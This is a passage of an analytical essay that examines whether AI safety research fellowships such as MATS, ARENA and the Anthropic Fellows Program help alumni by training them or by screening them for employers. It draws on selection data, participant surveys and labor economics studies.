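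Zurek writes that program staff are usually very skeptical of using AI models to review CVs, except sometimes to reject the most obvious mismatches. MATS went further and used its model's scores to decide much of the second stage. Its mentors also rejected many applicants, ranking fewer than one in four of those who reached them.

In the second stage, MATS gave applicants who wanted to run experiments a composite score between 0 and 4. Research skills made up 50 percent of it, technical execution 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. Half of the technical score came from machine-learning engineering, 30 percent from software engineering and 20 percent from mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they had applied to.

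A biologist might score 4 for research skills, 3 for each kind of engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical score would be 2.8. If her research is distant from AI safety, the multiplier cuts her research score from 4 to 2.4, and her composite is 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.35 × 2.8 + 0.15 × 3, or 2.63, slightly above the average of about 2.5 for people who reached the third stage. Someone with the same scores whose research was directly relevant would get 3.43.

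The formula therefore gives a large advantage to people who have already done research close to AI safety. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* reports that MATS chose the formula's weights by judgment, not by checking which skills had predicted good work.

The composite predicted the mentors' choices fairly well. MATS measures this with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The composite's AUC was 0.82 among everyone who applied to run experiments, but this is partly circular, since a low score kept most people from reaching the mentors. Among applicants who did reach the mentors, the AUC was 0.68.

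One reason it was not higher is that mentors want different things. In MATS's data, mentors in streams that study how AI models work internally gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while mentors in streams that work on keeping AI models under control cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

A stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run together gave applicants a five-hour research engineering test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* (2026) reports that other mentors ranked about 29 percent of the 80 people the stream rejected after the test. Among the 87 people who completed the test, MATS's composite had a correlation of only 0.05 with the results (95 percent confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26). They had all already passed several rounds of selection, so this is another case of severe range restriction. The result is too uncertain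 to show that the composite is useless, but it does not support the idea that the composite measures engineering ability.

Some streams also tested research taste by asking applicants to assess a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) reports that mentors ranked 47 percent of the applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12 percent of those whose answers fell below them. The results had almost no correlation with the composite, so the two seem to measure different things. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools on the test. On average they scored as high as the top group, but mentors ranked only three of them. The test will lose much of its value if the program fails to catch people who use AI to pass it.

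These results show only that some scores predict whom mentors choose. MATS analyzed the data before the mentors had rated the summer 2026 fellows, so it could not check whether the composite or the taste test predicts good research.

### A coding test that predicts admission but not performance

MATS could make that check for an older test. In the three cohorts before summer 2026, applicants took a standardized coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) compares their scores with admission decisions and with mentors' ratings of the fellows. A companion analysis, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), repeats the comparison with mentors' ratings using many parts of the application at once.

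| | Cohort 7 | Cohort 8 | Cohort 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test and admission (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Coding test and mentor ratings (correlation) | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Fellows in that comparison | 57 | 70 | 71 |
| Variation in mentor ratings that the application explains (R²) | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Fellows in that comparison | 57 | 67 | 55 |

In all three cohorts, applicants with higher coding scores were more likely to get in. Among the fellows, however, the scores had no clear relationship with mentors' ratings. MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight. But applicants for January 2027 may still spend three to five hours on a coding test.

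The data do not fully support this conclusion. Each correlation comes from a few dozen people and has a wide margin of error. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09 (95 percent confidence interval roughly −0.23 to 0.05). A strong positive relationship among fellows is therefore unlikely, but the relationship among all applicants could be quite different.

Part of the reason is range restriction, and the rest is that MATS admits people for several kinds of ability. A fellow with a poor coding score probably got in because she was unusually good at something else.

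For example, suppose 100 applicants divide equally into people who are good at both coding and research, at coding only, at research only, and at neither. Being good at coding adds 1 point to performance, and being good at research adds 2. Among all applicants, good coders average 2 points and weak coders average 1, so a coding test would be useful. Now suppose the program rejects only the people who are good at neither. The good coders still average 2 points, because half of them have 3 and half have 1. But the remaining weak coders are all good at research, so they average 2 as well. The coding test now seems to predict nothing, even though being good at coding still adds 1 point.

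The coding test may therefore work well for excluding people who cannot code but poorly for choosing between two plausible fellows. MATS similarly recommends using its composite as a minimum standard in the final stage.

### What the whole application predicts

The R² in the table is the share of the variation in mentors' ratings that a statistical model explains. The model used the coding score, education and background knowledge. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, it also used reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. The R² was 8, 34 and 26 percent for the three cohorts. MATS summarizes these results as less than 25 percent, which is wrong for two of them.

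The true predictive power is probably lower than the table suggests, because a model with many predictors and few people will partly fit coincidences, a problem called overfitting. Seven predictors unrelated to the ratings would explain, on average, about 11 percent of the variation among 67 fellows and 13 percent among 55. If the model had seven predictors, as MATS's description suggests, a standard adjustment for overfitting lowers the eighth cohort's figure to about 26 percent and the ninth's to about 15 percent. With three predictors, the seventh cohort's figure drops to about 3 percent.

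The adjusted figures correspond to correlations of about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, but range restriction lowers these, so the correlation among all applicants could well be higher. A validity of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for a full MATS application, but the three cohorts are too small and their results too different to confirm it.

The ratings may also be a poor measure of research. Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but a single factor accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in these scores. MATS calls this a halo effect, meaning that a mentor's overall impression of a fellow influences every score. People who are good at one of these things may also tend to be good at the others. MATS scores fellows' research plans separately, and these scores agree only weakly with the mentors' ratings.

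Noisy ratings make every selection method look less predictive than it is. If half of the variation in ratings were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35. Selection can make the problem worse, because raters find it harder to agree about people who are fairly similar. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes simulations in which this effect was substantial. Mentors also chose most of the fellows they rate, so they may be reluctant to admit a bad choice.

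For the same reasons, the ratings cannot show whether MATS has become better at choosing people. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) reports an average rating of 7.20 out of 10 for the sixth cohort, then 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for the next three. MATS added a partial central review for the ninth cohort but sees no clear jump in quality. The share of fellows rated at least 8 rose from 25 percent in the eighth cohort to 40 percent in the ninth, but MATS had to calculate the ninth cohort's overall ratings differently.

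MATS suggests that the applicant pool now limits the quality of its fellows more than the selection method does. This may be true, but flat ratings are weak evidence for it. Mentors may judge each fellow against their previous fellows. If so, the fellows could get better every year while the average rating stayed close to 7.

### Judging junior researchers in person

Experienced researchers also find it hard to tell which newcomers will do well. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), a blog post by LawrenceC, then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, includes a small test by an anonymous senior colleague in the field. The colleague listed 60 junior people who already wanted to work on AI safety when they met, guessed how promising each had seemed then, and rated how promising each seemed now.

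The average change was 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large when most of the ratings were between 5 and 8. The correlation between the two sets of ratings would be about 0.35 if both had a standard deviation of 1.2, close to zero if it were 1.0, and almost 0.6 if it were 1.5. The two people the colleague now rated highest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

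This is one person's opinion of 60 acquaintances, and the colleague reconstructed the first impressions from memory. Knowing how people had turned out may have made those impressions seem more accurate than they were. The later ratings also reflect any training and luck people had after the first meeting, which nobody could have seen at the time.

Working with someone for months provides much more information than a meeting, but some uncertainty remains. The post *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* collects stories of people who did well after setbacks. In it, Beth Barnes, who ran the Alignment Research Center's evaluations project, says she probably scored below the usual admission standard on a machine-learning bootcamp's coding test. Because the post collects only success stories, it cannot show how often people do well after such setbacks.

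Barnes writes that when hiring, she was often very unsure whom to keep, even after extended work trials. She cared most about how quickly people would improve, and found that even harder to judge than their current skills. Their performance also seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them. If fellowships are similar, a mentor's rating partly reflects how well the mentor managed the fellow, which no application or work test could have predicted.

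## The case that fellowships build skill

According to the human-capital view, fellows do better after a fellowship because it made them more capable. For this to be true, fellows must lack some research skills when they arrive, learn them through a few months of supervised work, and keep them afterwards, and those skills must help explain their later success. There is reasonable evidence that fellows learn something useful, but much weaker evidence that the learning lasts or that it explains why so many alumni work in AI safety.

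### What fellows are supposed to learn, and from whom

In MATS's report on its summer 2023 program, Rocket, Gil and colleagues divide the research ability it aims to develop into depth, breadth and taste. Depth means understanding one specialist area thoroughly and having enough skill in programming, machine learning or mathematics to do new research in it. Breadth means knowing the field's organizations, its research agendas and useful results from related subjects. Taste is good judgment about what to work on, including which assumptions to question and when to give up on an idea. MATS also expects fellows to develop a "theory of change", an explanation of how their project would make AI less dangerous.

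Fellows are meant to learn most of this by doing research and getting criticism from someone more experienced. One fellow from that summer attributed more than 90 percent of the program's effect to talking with the mentor about research, which exposed small misconceptions. Another had absorbed the mentor's way of thinking and thought they would have worked on far less promising projects without it. Overall, 61 percent of fellows said that at least half the value of MATS came from their mentor.

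However, mentors provide more than teaching. A fellow who put the mentor's share at 50 percent mentioned good advice on research direction, access to more models, a large computing budget and introductions to future collaborators. Of these, only the advice would have directly made the fellow a better researcher.

The amount of practice also varied. About half the fellows said their mentor discussed only the broad outline of the project, while the rest had mentors who went into the details. Roughly a quarter had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter worked on a project the mentor had assigned or put on a list. A fellow who is handed a problem may learn a lot about running experiments but gets little practice in choosing what to study.

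Fellows also learn from each other. One said that the cohort talked about research all day, so people quickly heard when an approach would fail or which paper they should read. This fellow guessed that these conversations made them about three times faster at improving their research ideas.

Research managers, whom MATS introduced more widely in winter 2023-24, seem to help mainly with getting the work done. MATS reports that the median fellow said a manager helped them accomplish 10 percent more and gave them 10 extra productive hours. Ten hours is about 2.5 percent of a ten-week, full-time program, so either the managers also helped fellows use the rest of their time better or the fellows were guessing. In a pilot of the role, the manager also wrote the weekly progress reports for the mentor, which saved the fellows time but gave them less practice explaining their work.

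### What fellows lack when they arrive

Most fellows do not need a basic programming course. In winter 2023-24, 40 percent of the fellows MATS accepted had perfect scores on its coding test, compared with 15 percent of applicants.

Mentors also rated their fellows' technical skills highly. In summer 2023 they gave the average fellow 7.0 out of 10, where 5 was an average researcher in that area and 10 was world class. The program may have built some of that skill. But the next winter, mentors gave an average of 7.4 halfway through the program, after about five weeks with their fellows. Unless the fellows improved extraordinarily quickly or the mentors rated them generously, they must have arrived with a good deal of ability.

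Fellows are more likely to lack knowledge specific to AI safety. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for safety research, asked participants to rate themselves before and after its May–June 2026 session. Twelve of the 26 who finished had doctorates or were working towards one, but on arrival the group rated itself an average of only 3.7 out of 10 for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. An excellent researcher from another field, such as particle physics, may not know how to investigate a language model.

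The first claim is therefore plausible for specialist knowledge and perhaps for taste, but weak for general technical ability. It is also much more plausible for a student who has never run an experiment on an AI model than for the senior official in the IAPS policy fellowship.

### How fellows and mentors rated the gains

The two MATS reports contain the most detailed ratings of skill in a research fellowship. They describe earlier, shorter versions of the program. The research phase had 60 fellows for eight weeks in summer 2023 and 63 for ten weeks the following winter. Of the winter fellows, 56 filled in the final survey. All the ratings below are averages on ten-point scales.

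| | Fellows, summer 2023 | Fellows, winter 2023-24 | Mentors, summer 2023 | Mentors, winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | 7.2 for improvement | +1.53 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Breadth of knowledge | +1.75 | +1.93 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Research taste | 6.9 for improvement | +1.35 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | 5.9 for improvement | +1.25 | – | 7.0 |

The figures with a plus sign are changes in ratings between the start and end of the research phase. A 10 for breadth, for instance, meant that a fellow could talk to a researcher at any major alignment organization and sound fluent in its agenda. The other summer figures come from asking fellows once, at the end, how much they had improved. For technical depth, 1 meant no improvement compared with what they would otherwise have done that summer, and 10 meant a significant improvement.

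A 6.9 for improvement in taste sounds like a much larger gain than a rise of 1.35 points. The cohorts were different and may have improved by different amounts, but much of the contrast probably comes from how the questions were worded. People who have just finished an intense summer are likely to say that it helped them a lot. Asking them to rate their ability twice, without showing them their first answer, makes it harder for them to exaggerate.

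Even the change scores have problems. A fellow who discovers how much she did not know may raise or lower her standards for what counts as a 7. Two fellows in summer 2023 rated their breadth a point lower at the end than at the start. Rocket and colleagues suggest that these fellows were inconsistent or had originally overestimated what they knew. But spending two months on one narrow problem may actually have left them less familiar with everything else.

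Fellows would also have learned something elsewhere. Without MATS, 46 percent of the summer fellows said they might have studied independently, and 50 percent said they might have done independent research (they could choose more than one answer). If a fellow's technical skill rose by 1.5 points but would have risen by 1 point through independent study, the program added only half a point. When summer fellows answered the question about technical depth, they did compare MATS with what they would have done otherwise. That is an advantage, but they had to guess how much they would have learned without the program.

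The mentors' ratings measure how good fellows were, not how much they had improved. The same is true of the winter mentors' forecasts. Those mentors thought that 77 percent of the 56 fellows they evaluated could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, and that 41 percent could get an offer from an AI lab's safety team. A program that chose excellent people and taught them nothing could get the same forecasts.

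There is some outside evidence that fellows learn grant writing. At the start of the summer 2023 research phase, 70 percent of fellows felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal, and by the end 80 percent felt confident. Confidence rose almost identically that winter, when the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, funded 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to it for the MATS extension. But MATS had designed the fellows' research plans to be reusable in these applications, and one of the fund's grantmakers held a workshop on how it makes decisions. Fellows may have learned to plan research better, or just to write proposals that suited this fund. Nobody knows how many of the 42 would have won grants before the program.

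### Newer measurements from taught courses

ARENA's measurements are more recent and more specific. Its participants rated themselves at the start and end of the 2026 course, with these average results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Designing tests of language models | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Building one standard reinforcement-learning agent (DQN) | 3.3 | 7.9 |
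| Building another (PPO) | 2.9 | 7.6 |

The last two rows are the most convincing, because someone who has just built an agent can judge whether she can build one more easily than whether her research taste is a 6 or a 7. ARENA also asked participants whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most thought they had been about right, two thought they had been too generous, and a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves. For that minority, the measured gain is larger than the true one.

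Participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken about 9.6 weeks, so the five-week course saved them roughly a month. Without the course, some might never have learned it. One participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all.

TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* supports this explanation. TARA teaches the ARENA curriculum part-time, with sessions on Saturdays. On average, participants estimated a 41.8 percent chance that they would have finished the curriculum on their own, and nine of the 19 who answered estimated 30 percent or less. If these estimates are accurate, only about eight of the 19 would have finished on their own. A course can therefore build skill even when all its materials are free online and its students are able to teach themselves.

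This is good evidence that short programs can teach technical depth. It is weaker evidence about research taste, because ARENA mostly sets exercises with known answers, while fellows work on open questions. ARENA also took its final ratings on the last day of the course, when the material was fresh.

Learning on a course also doesn't necessarily explain what happens to people afterwards. Six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety or alignment when ARENA's course ended, but all six had received their offers before it began. Without knowing when the offers came, someone could easily conclude that the improvement in their ratings had led to the jobs.

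### What alumni credit

Asking alumni what helped them is a more direct way to test whether skill explains their success. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. According to MATS's summary, alumni mostly credited connections and a stronger résumé, and mentioned direct skill development less often. That would be the strongest evidence so far against the human-capital view, since it comes from the people the program was meant to train.

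The survey's own numbers do not support the summary.

| How MATS helped | Alumni who named it |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill was the most common answer, although its lead of two people over the résumé is too small to be meaningful. It falls behind only if the résumé, connections and mentor's reference are combined, for 75 mentions, or 60 percent of the total.

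Adding up these mentions is not entirely fair, because some people must have named more than one benefit to produce 126 mentions from 123 respondents. Someone who left with a better résumé, new contacts and a reference could count three times, while someone who had learned to code, choose problems and write papers would count once. The 75 mentions could come from as few as 30 people. MATS does not report how many people answered this question, so the share of alumni who named skill is also unknown.

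Alumni seem to value the training about as much as any other single benefit, and many also think the credential and the contacts mattered. This is equally strong evidence against the claim that fellowships work only by teaching and the claim that they teach nothing.

Defenders of the human-capital view could argue that even these figures understate learning. A fellow remembers the mentor who recommended her for a job but may not notice her experimental design improving a little each week. In MATS's earlier survey, from 2024, one alumnus said that getting to know the field was "an osmosis process and hard to attribute to specific people".

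There is some truth in this, but credentials can also help applicants without their noticing. An applicant who gets an interview rarely finds out whether her code or the fellowship's name impressed the hiring manager. People may also prefer to believe that they succeeded because they became good at research, which would bias their answers the other way, toward crediting skill. And the summer 2023 fellows had no trouble describing what they had learned; one reported going from "very rudimentary" machine-learning skills to those of a reasonable researcher.

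The survey was also voluntary, and MATS expects that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. About four fifths of the 106 people in its analysis came from the sixth to eighth cohorts, so many had recently been looking for work, which is when a line on a résumé is most useful. Alumni who have been in a job for five years might give more credit to what they learned, or might have forgotten that they learned it in the program.

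Training and screening also overlap. A mentor may write a strong reference because a fellow improved so much during the program. The reference then gets her the job, but she would not have earned that reference without the training.

### What a published paper shows

Programs often cite their fellows' papers as evidence of success. Anthropic says that more than 65 percent of fellows in its Fellows Program have published work from their fellowship. One project studied "subliminal learning", in which one AI model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. This record is impressive for a four-month program, and it shows that many fellows can contribute to serious research during a fellowship.

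Fellows work under unusually good conditions, however. They work closely with the Anthropic researchers who proposed their projects, and each has about $15,000 a month for computing over the four months. The program is also designed to produce public results such as papers. A competent programmer with an expert's idea, a large budget and weekly advice might well publish something without learning how to find the next good idea herself.

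The publication rate also has no baseline. Anthropic looks for people who can already do research, and some of them would probably have published during those four months anyway. If 40 percent would have, the program raised the rate by 25 percentage points, but part of that increase would come from the budget and the mentor's ideas rather than from anything the fellows learned.

A lack of publications is equally ambiguous evidence of how much a fellow learned. A fellow may spend three months finding out that a promising idea does not work, a useful result that often can't be published. In 2023, some MATS mentors encouraged fellows to change projects often to develop better research taste, even if they produced less. At the end of that summer, 75 percent of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, more than at the start. A program focused only on papers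 would discourage this exploration and might teach less as a result.

Papers are useful as credentials. LASR Labs, a 13-week research program in London, tells applicants that it will help them get a job by giving them a published result and evidence that they can do research. Three papers from the program appeared at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025. Peer reviewers at a leading machine-learning conference independently check the quality of the work, but they judge the paper as a whole and can't tell how much of it the supervisor contributed.

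Publications after the fellowship are better evidence, since the fellow may no longer have her mentor's help. In the 2025 alumni survey, about 77 percent of respondents from the fourth to seventh cohorts reported at least one paper since MATS, compared with 36 percent from the eighth, who had had less time to publish. But some of these papers probably began as fellowship projects, and MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* points out that the choice of mentor, the project and later opportunities affect who publishes. A fellow who joins an AI company also gets colleagues, ideas and computing there that can help her publish.

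Selection also explains part of the pattern. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that models based on fellows' applications predicted who would publish after the program, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78 across cohorts. Reviewers' scores for applicants' earlier publications were the most consistent predictor. MATS tested the models on the same fellows it had used to build them, so their true accuracy is probably lower. Still, fellows who had published before MATS tended to publish after it, as one would expect if the program had mainly picked productive researchers.

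### What would be better evidence of learning

MATS could measure changes in fellows' research taste directly by repeating its research-taste test in their last week with a new question of similar difficulty. Experienced researchers would grade both answers without knowing which came first, so the result would not depend on fellows' opinions of themselves.

In summer 2023, a MATS staff member and seven alumni graded the research plans that fellows wrote midway through the program, giving an average of 74 out of 100. Fellows lost the most points on explaining what danger they were addressing and how their work would reduce it. MATS had no plans from the first week for comparison, so the grades don't show whether fellows had improved.

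The best test of whether fellows' skills last would be the first project that a former fellow chooses and leads without help, perhaps a year after the program and on an ordinary budget. Other researchers could judge whether the question was worth asking and whether the experiments answered it. The MATS extension allows an earlier test, because fellows are supposed to become more independent of their mentors as it goes on. If they had mainly been relying on their mentors' judgment, their choice of experiments should get worse as they receive less help.

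## The case that fellowships screen for employers and grantmakers

On the screening view, fellowships help alumni mainly by showing other people how good they are at research. Several months of joint work reveal much more about someone's research ability than an application does. On this view, so many alumni find jobs because employers and grantmakers act on what they learn. There is decent evidence that employers look for this information and use it, but it is much harder to show that screening explains most placements.

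MATS's own data give some support to the claim about applications, since fellows' applications explained less than half of the variation in mentors' later ratings. An employer with only a CV and a cover letter is probably no better informed than MATS was.

### What employers say they look for

The best evidence on hiring comes from John Teichman, whose work Zurek cites. In the last quarter of 2025, he interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organizations, think tanks and government bodies. He found that employers gave the most weight to having worked directly with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, and less to credentials, interviews or even publications.

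Teichman traces this to a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the supervision drops, and extra funding doesn't change that. An organization that makes an unsuitable hire therefore loses supervision time that a better junior could have used, as well as the salary. Most organizations respond by hiring only people who need little supervision. Some of the larger ones, however, had staff who could supervise more people but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount.

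A fellowship lets a mentor learn about someone without spending much time on supervision. A mentor who meets a fellow for one hour a week spends 12 hours in meetings over the main phase of MATS. A supervisor who helps a new employee for an hour every working day spends that much time in about two and a half weeks, and must then dismiss the employee if she proves unsuitable.

But three months may not be long enough to show whether a fellow can work independently, which is what employers most want to know. Interviewees told Teichman that fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. The longer MATS extension should provide better evidence of this.

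A mentor's recommendation also matters less for some jobs. At the leading AI companies, building safety techniques into products is a separate job from research. It usually requires years of software engineering experience, and the companies tend to fill these posts with their own engineers. In policy, where Teichman did fewer interviews, employers wanted people who had worked in government and understood how it makes decisions, which a good reference for a standalone research project would not show.

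MATS conducted only 23 interviews, and it also chose the organizations and interpreted the answers. It has an obvious interest in finding that fellowships matter to employers. Interviewees may also have described their hiring as more careful than it is. But MATS published their complaint that programs as long as its own are too short, which makes the rest of the account somewhat easier to believe.

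### Admission, references and finished work

A fellow can show an employer that a program admitted her, that her mentor recommends her, and that she has produced good research.

Admission is the only one of these that she has on the first day. It may get her an interview, but it can't help an employer choose between two fellows from the same cohort. How informative it is also depends on how accurately the program selects fellows. Anthropic tells applicants to its own fellowship that it cares much more about their ability to do research than about their credentials.

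A mentor's references can help distinguish between fellows if the mentor doesn't praise them all equally. Teichman's interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". They gave much more weight to references from a known safety researcher whose standards they understood.

Suppose that 20 of 100 fellows would make excellent researchers. If a mentor praises all 100, an employer still has only a 20 percent chance of picking an excellent one. Now suppose another mentor strongly recommends 16 of the 20 excellent fellows and 8 of the other 80. Two thirds of the 24 fellows she recommends are excellent, compared with about 5 percent of the remaining 76. Her references are useful to employers because they make the 76 fellows she doesn't recommend look worse than they did before.

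Mentors have some reason to give generous references, since they may like their fellows and want the program to look successful. In a small field, a mentor who exaggerates will soon meet the employer she misled, which discourages exaggeration, but this restraint will weaken as the field grows. A reference is also worth more if the employer has heard of the mentor, which is partly luck for the fellow.

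Even an employer who knows nobody at the program can inspect a fellow's finished research. But her contribution is hard to separate from her mentor's, and AI tools make this harder. Interviewees told Teichman that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is poorly designed, while junior engineers often accept it. Someone who watched a fellow reject bad solutions knows more about her judgment than someone who sees only the final code.

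Alumni rate references as somewhat less important than employers do. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, fewer people credited a mentor's reference than credited a stronger résumé or improved skill. This is only mild evidence against Teichman's finding, because candidates seldom learn what a referee said about them or how much it mattered.

### Anthropic's program as a long work trial

The Anthropic Fellows Program is the clearest case of an employer watching people work before it hires them. Anthropic announced the pilot as a way to broaden the pool of safety researchers, particularly by helping mid-career technical professionals enter the field. It planned to support 10 to 15 fellows for six months without employing them. In later notices, however, it asked for people interested in a full-time job at the company.

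Anthropic has given several figures for how many fellows joined the company or received offers from it. According to a repost of one of its notices, Anthropic said that over 40 percent of the first cohort had joined full-time. A job description from around January 2026 put the share of earlier fellows who had received an Anthropic offer at over 40 percent. Another version put the share who received offers at 25 to 50 percent, and the current figure for past fellows who have joined is more than 35 percent. Fellows can decline offers, so the share who received one must be at least as high as the share who joined.

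The apparent fall from 40 to 35 percent is not good evidence that fellows have become weaker. The program has grown from a small pilot to more than 200 participants, and the number of suitable jobs may not have grown as fast.

The program is expensive as a work trial. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the stipend at a little more than $65,000 over four months, and research expenses such as computing add roughly $60,000. If 35 percent of fellows join, Anthropic spends about $360,000 for each one it hires, before counting its researchers' time. It probably wouldn't spend this much just to identify good researchers unless ordinary interviews were very unreliable. More likely, it also values the research, which most fellows publish.

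The 35 percent figure doesn't measure how much Anthropic learns from watching its fellows. If it had 100 fellows and 35 jobs, and half of the fellows would do well in those jobs, choosing at random would get it 17 or 18 good researchers. If four months of observation helped it choose well, it might get 30. The conversion rate would be 35 percent in both cases. Comparing how former fellows and people hired through ordinary interviews later perform would be much more informative. It would also help to know how well fellows' original applications predict who gets an offer, because if they predict it almost perfectly, the four months added little information.

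The conversion rate also doesn't show whether the program caused the hires. Anthropic selects fellows who can already do research and want to work there, so some of them would have applied for jobs and gotten them without the program. The rate is also consistent with fellows learning a great deal, since some may have earned their offers through skills they acquired during the program.

Some fellows who did not join Anthropic may have declined an offer or gone back to a degree, rather than been rejected. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows to work full-time on safety elsewhere, but gives no number. Other employers might count it heavily against a fellow that Anthropic did not hire her, even if she declined an offer.

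### How grantmakers use fellowship records

There is far less evidence about grantmakers. Teichman interviewed funders, but MATS Research combines their views with those of employers and focuses on hiring. The Long-Term Future Fund supported most of the MATS fellows who applied to it in winter 2023-24, but it is impossible to say whether the fellowship counted in their favor without the funding rate for similar applicants from outside MATS.

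The best-documented example is MATS's own extension, which is effectively a grant for further research. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and the fellow's work. Admission to the fellowship plays no part, because every applicant is already a fellow. MATS accepts most extension applicants, so the decision mainly screens out the weakest.

In principle, a grantmaker needs this information more than an employer does. A manager sees a new employee every week and can correct a mistaken first impression, while a grantmaker may see only an occasional report from an independent researcher. But a grantmaker can also take more chances, because a six-month grant ends on its own, while an employer has to dismiss someone to end a bad hire.

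### Training people in order to screen them

The same program can both train people and screen them. In *Why Do Temporary Help Firms Provide Free General Skills Training?*, Autor (2001) studied American agencies that supply workers to client companies for short assignments. Many taught word processing, data entry and other computer skills for free, usually before or between assignments. Trainees did not have to stay afterwards.

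Becker's theory predicts that workers will pay for general training like this, normally by accepting lower wages while they learn. But the agencies' trainees earned nothing during the courses, so they had no wages to give up. The agencies paid the whole cost in advance and risked losing the money.

Autor argues that the courses helped the agency attract able workers and identify them. Able people learn faster, so a free course is worth more to them. Offering training with slightly lower pay therefore attracts people who expect to do well and deters others. The agency then tests workers before and after the course to see who learns quickly. Competitors don't have this information yet, so for a while the agency can pay its best workers less than they are worth and recover the cost of the training. This works only if the course teaches something useful, because otherwise able workers would have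 no reason to accept the lower pay.

He tested the theory mainly on a 1994 government survey of 1,002 agency offices, which included the wages of 333,888 workers. A smaller survey of agencies provided data on permanent jobs and on the markup. The markup is the difference between what the client pays and the worker's wage, as a percentage of that wage.

| Offices that offered training, compared with those that did not | Difference |
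|---|---|
| Wages, when the office offered computer training | about 2% lower |
| Wages, when the office trained all workers or all volunteers | about 2.5% lower |
| The same, among offices of the same company | about 5% lower |
| Workers whom clients hired permanently in a month | about 6 percentage points more, from a base of 10.5% |
| Markup charged to clients | about 5.5 percentage points higher |

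The wage gap appeared only where training was open to everyone. Where the agency picked the trainees or a client paid for the course, Autor found no clear difference. This fits his theory, since workers can't select themselves into a course that someone else chooses for them.

The higher rate of permanent hiring is harder to interpret. Offices that trained their workers were also more likely to require a high school diploma, earlier experience and good English. Their workers may have found permanent jobs because they were better to begin with, because they had learned more, or because the agency knew whom to send. Autor shows that agencies can profit from combining training with screening, but not how much each contributes to the higher hiring rate.

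A fellowship could work in much the same way. Able researchers probably gain more from a good mentor, so good mentors attract them, and the project then shows who learns quickly. Beth Barnes found that how quickly people improve was both the most important thing to know when hiring and the hardest to judge. A one-day test can't measure this, so a program that stopped teaching in order to screen more cheaply would lose what a mentor can observe over three months.

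MATS has a different business model from Autor's agencies, which made money because they knew something about their workers that competitors did not. Donors fund MATS, and its mentors share what they know about fellows in references. Anthropic's fellowship is closer to the agencies, because the company's own staff are the first to learn who is good.

### What a public evaluation is worth

Screening can also help newcomers without teaching them anything. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, notes that nobody knows how good an inexperienced worker is until someone hires her. If everyone can then see how she did, she gets better offers, but the employer who took the risk gets nothing extra. Employers will therefore hire too few newcomers unless the newcomers can compensate them. Stiglitz made a similar argument about firms that discover good workers.

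Pallais tested this by hiring 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and posting public evaluations of them, some detailed and some coarse. Getting one of these jobs substantially improved a worker's later employment, and so did getting a detailed evaluation instead of a coarse one.

She chose the workers at random, so their success can't have come from her picking better ones. The job might have taught them something, but both the workers with detailed evaluations and those with coarse ones had done it, so the gap between them must come from the information that later employers could see. This is the clearest evidence here that an evaluation can change someone's career without changing their skills.

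Pallais's study of online workers does not directly estimate the effect of fellowships. An employer can judge an online worker's output quickly, while a research project may take months and still be hard to assess. Fellows have also already passed a selection process, so a good report on them may surprise employers less. And some of the workers Pallais helped may have taken jobs that would have gone to others.

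Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, found that few new freelancers try to compensate employers by working for very little, though in theory a newcomer could. The workers they surveyed thought that employers would take a low price as a sign of poor quality, and were unsure of their own ability. If a junior researcher offers to work for free, the employer also still has to find someone to supervise her, which is a bigger burden than her wage.

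### People the screen may miss

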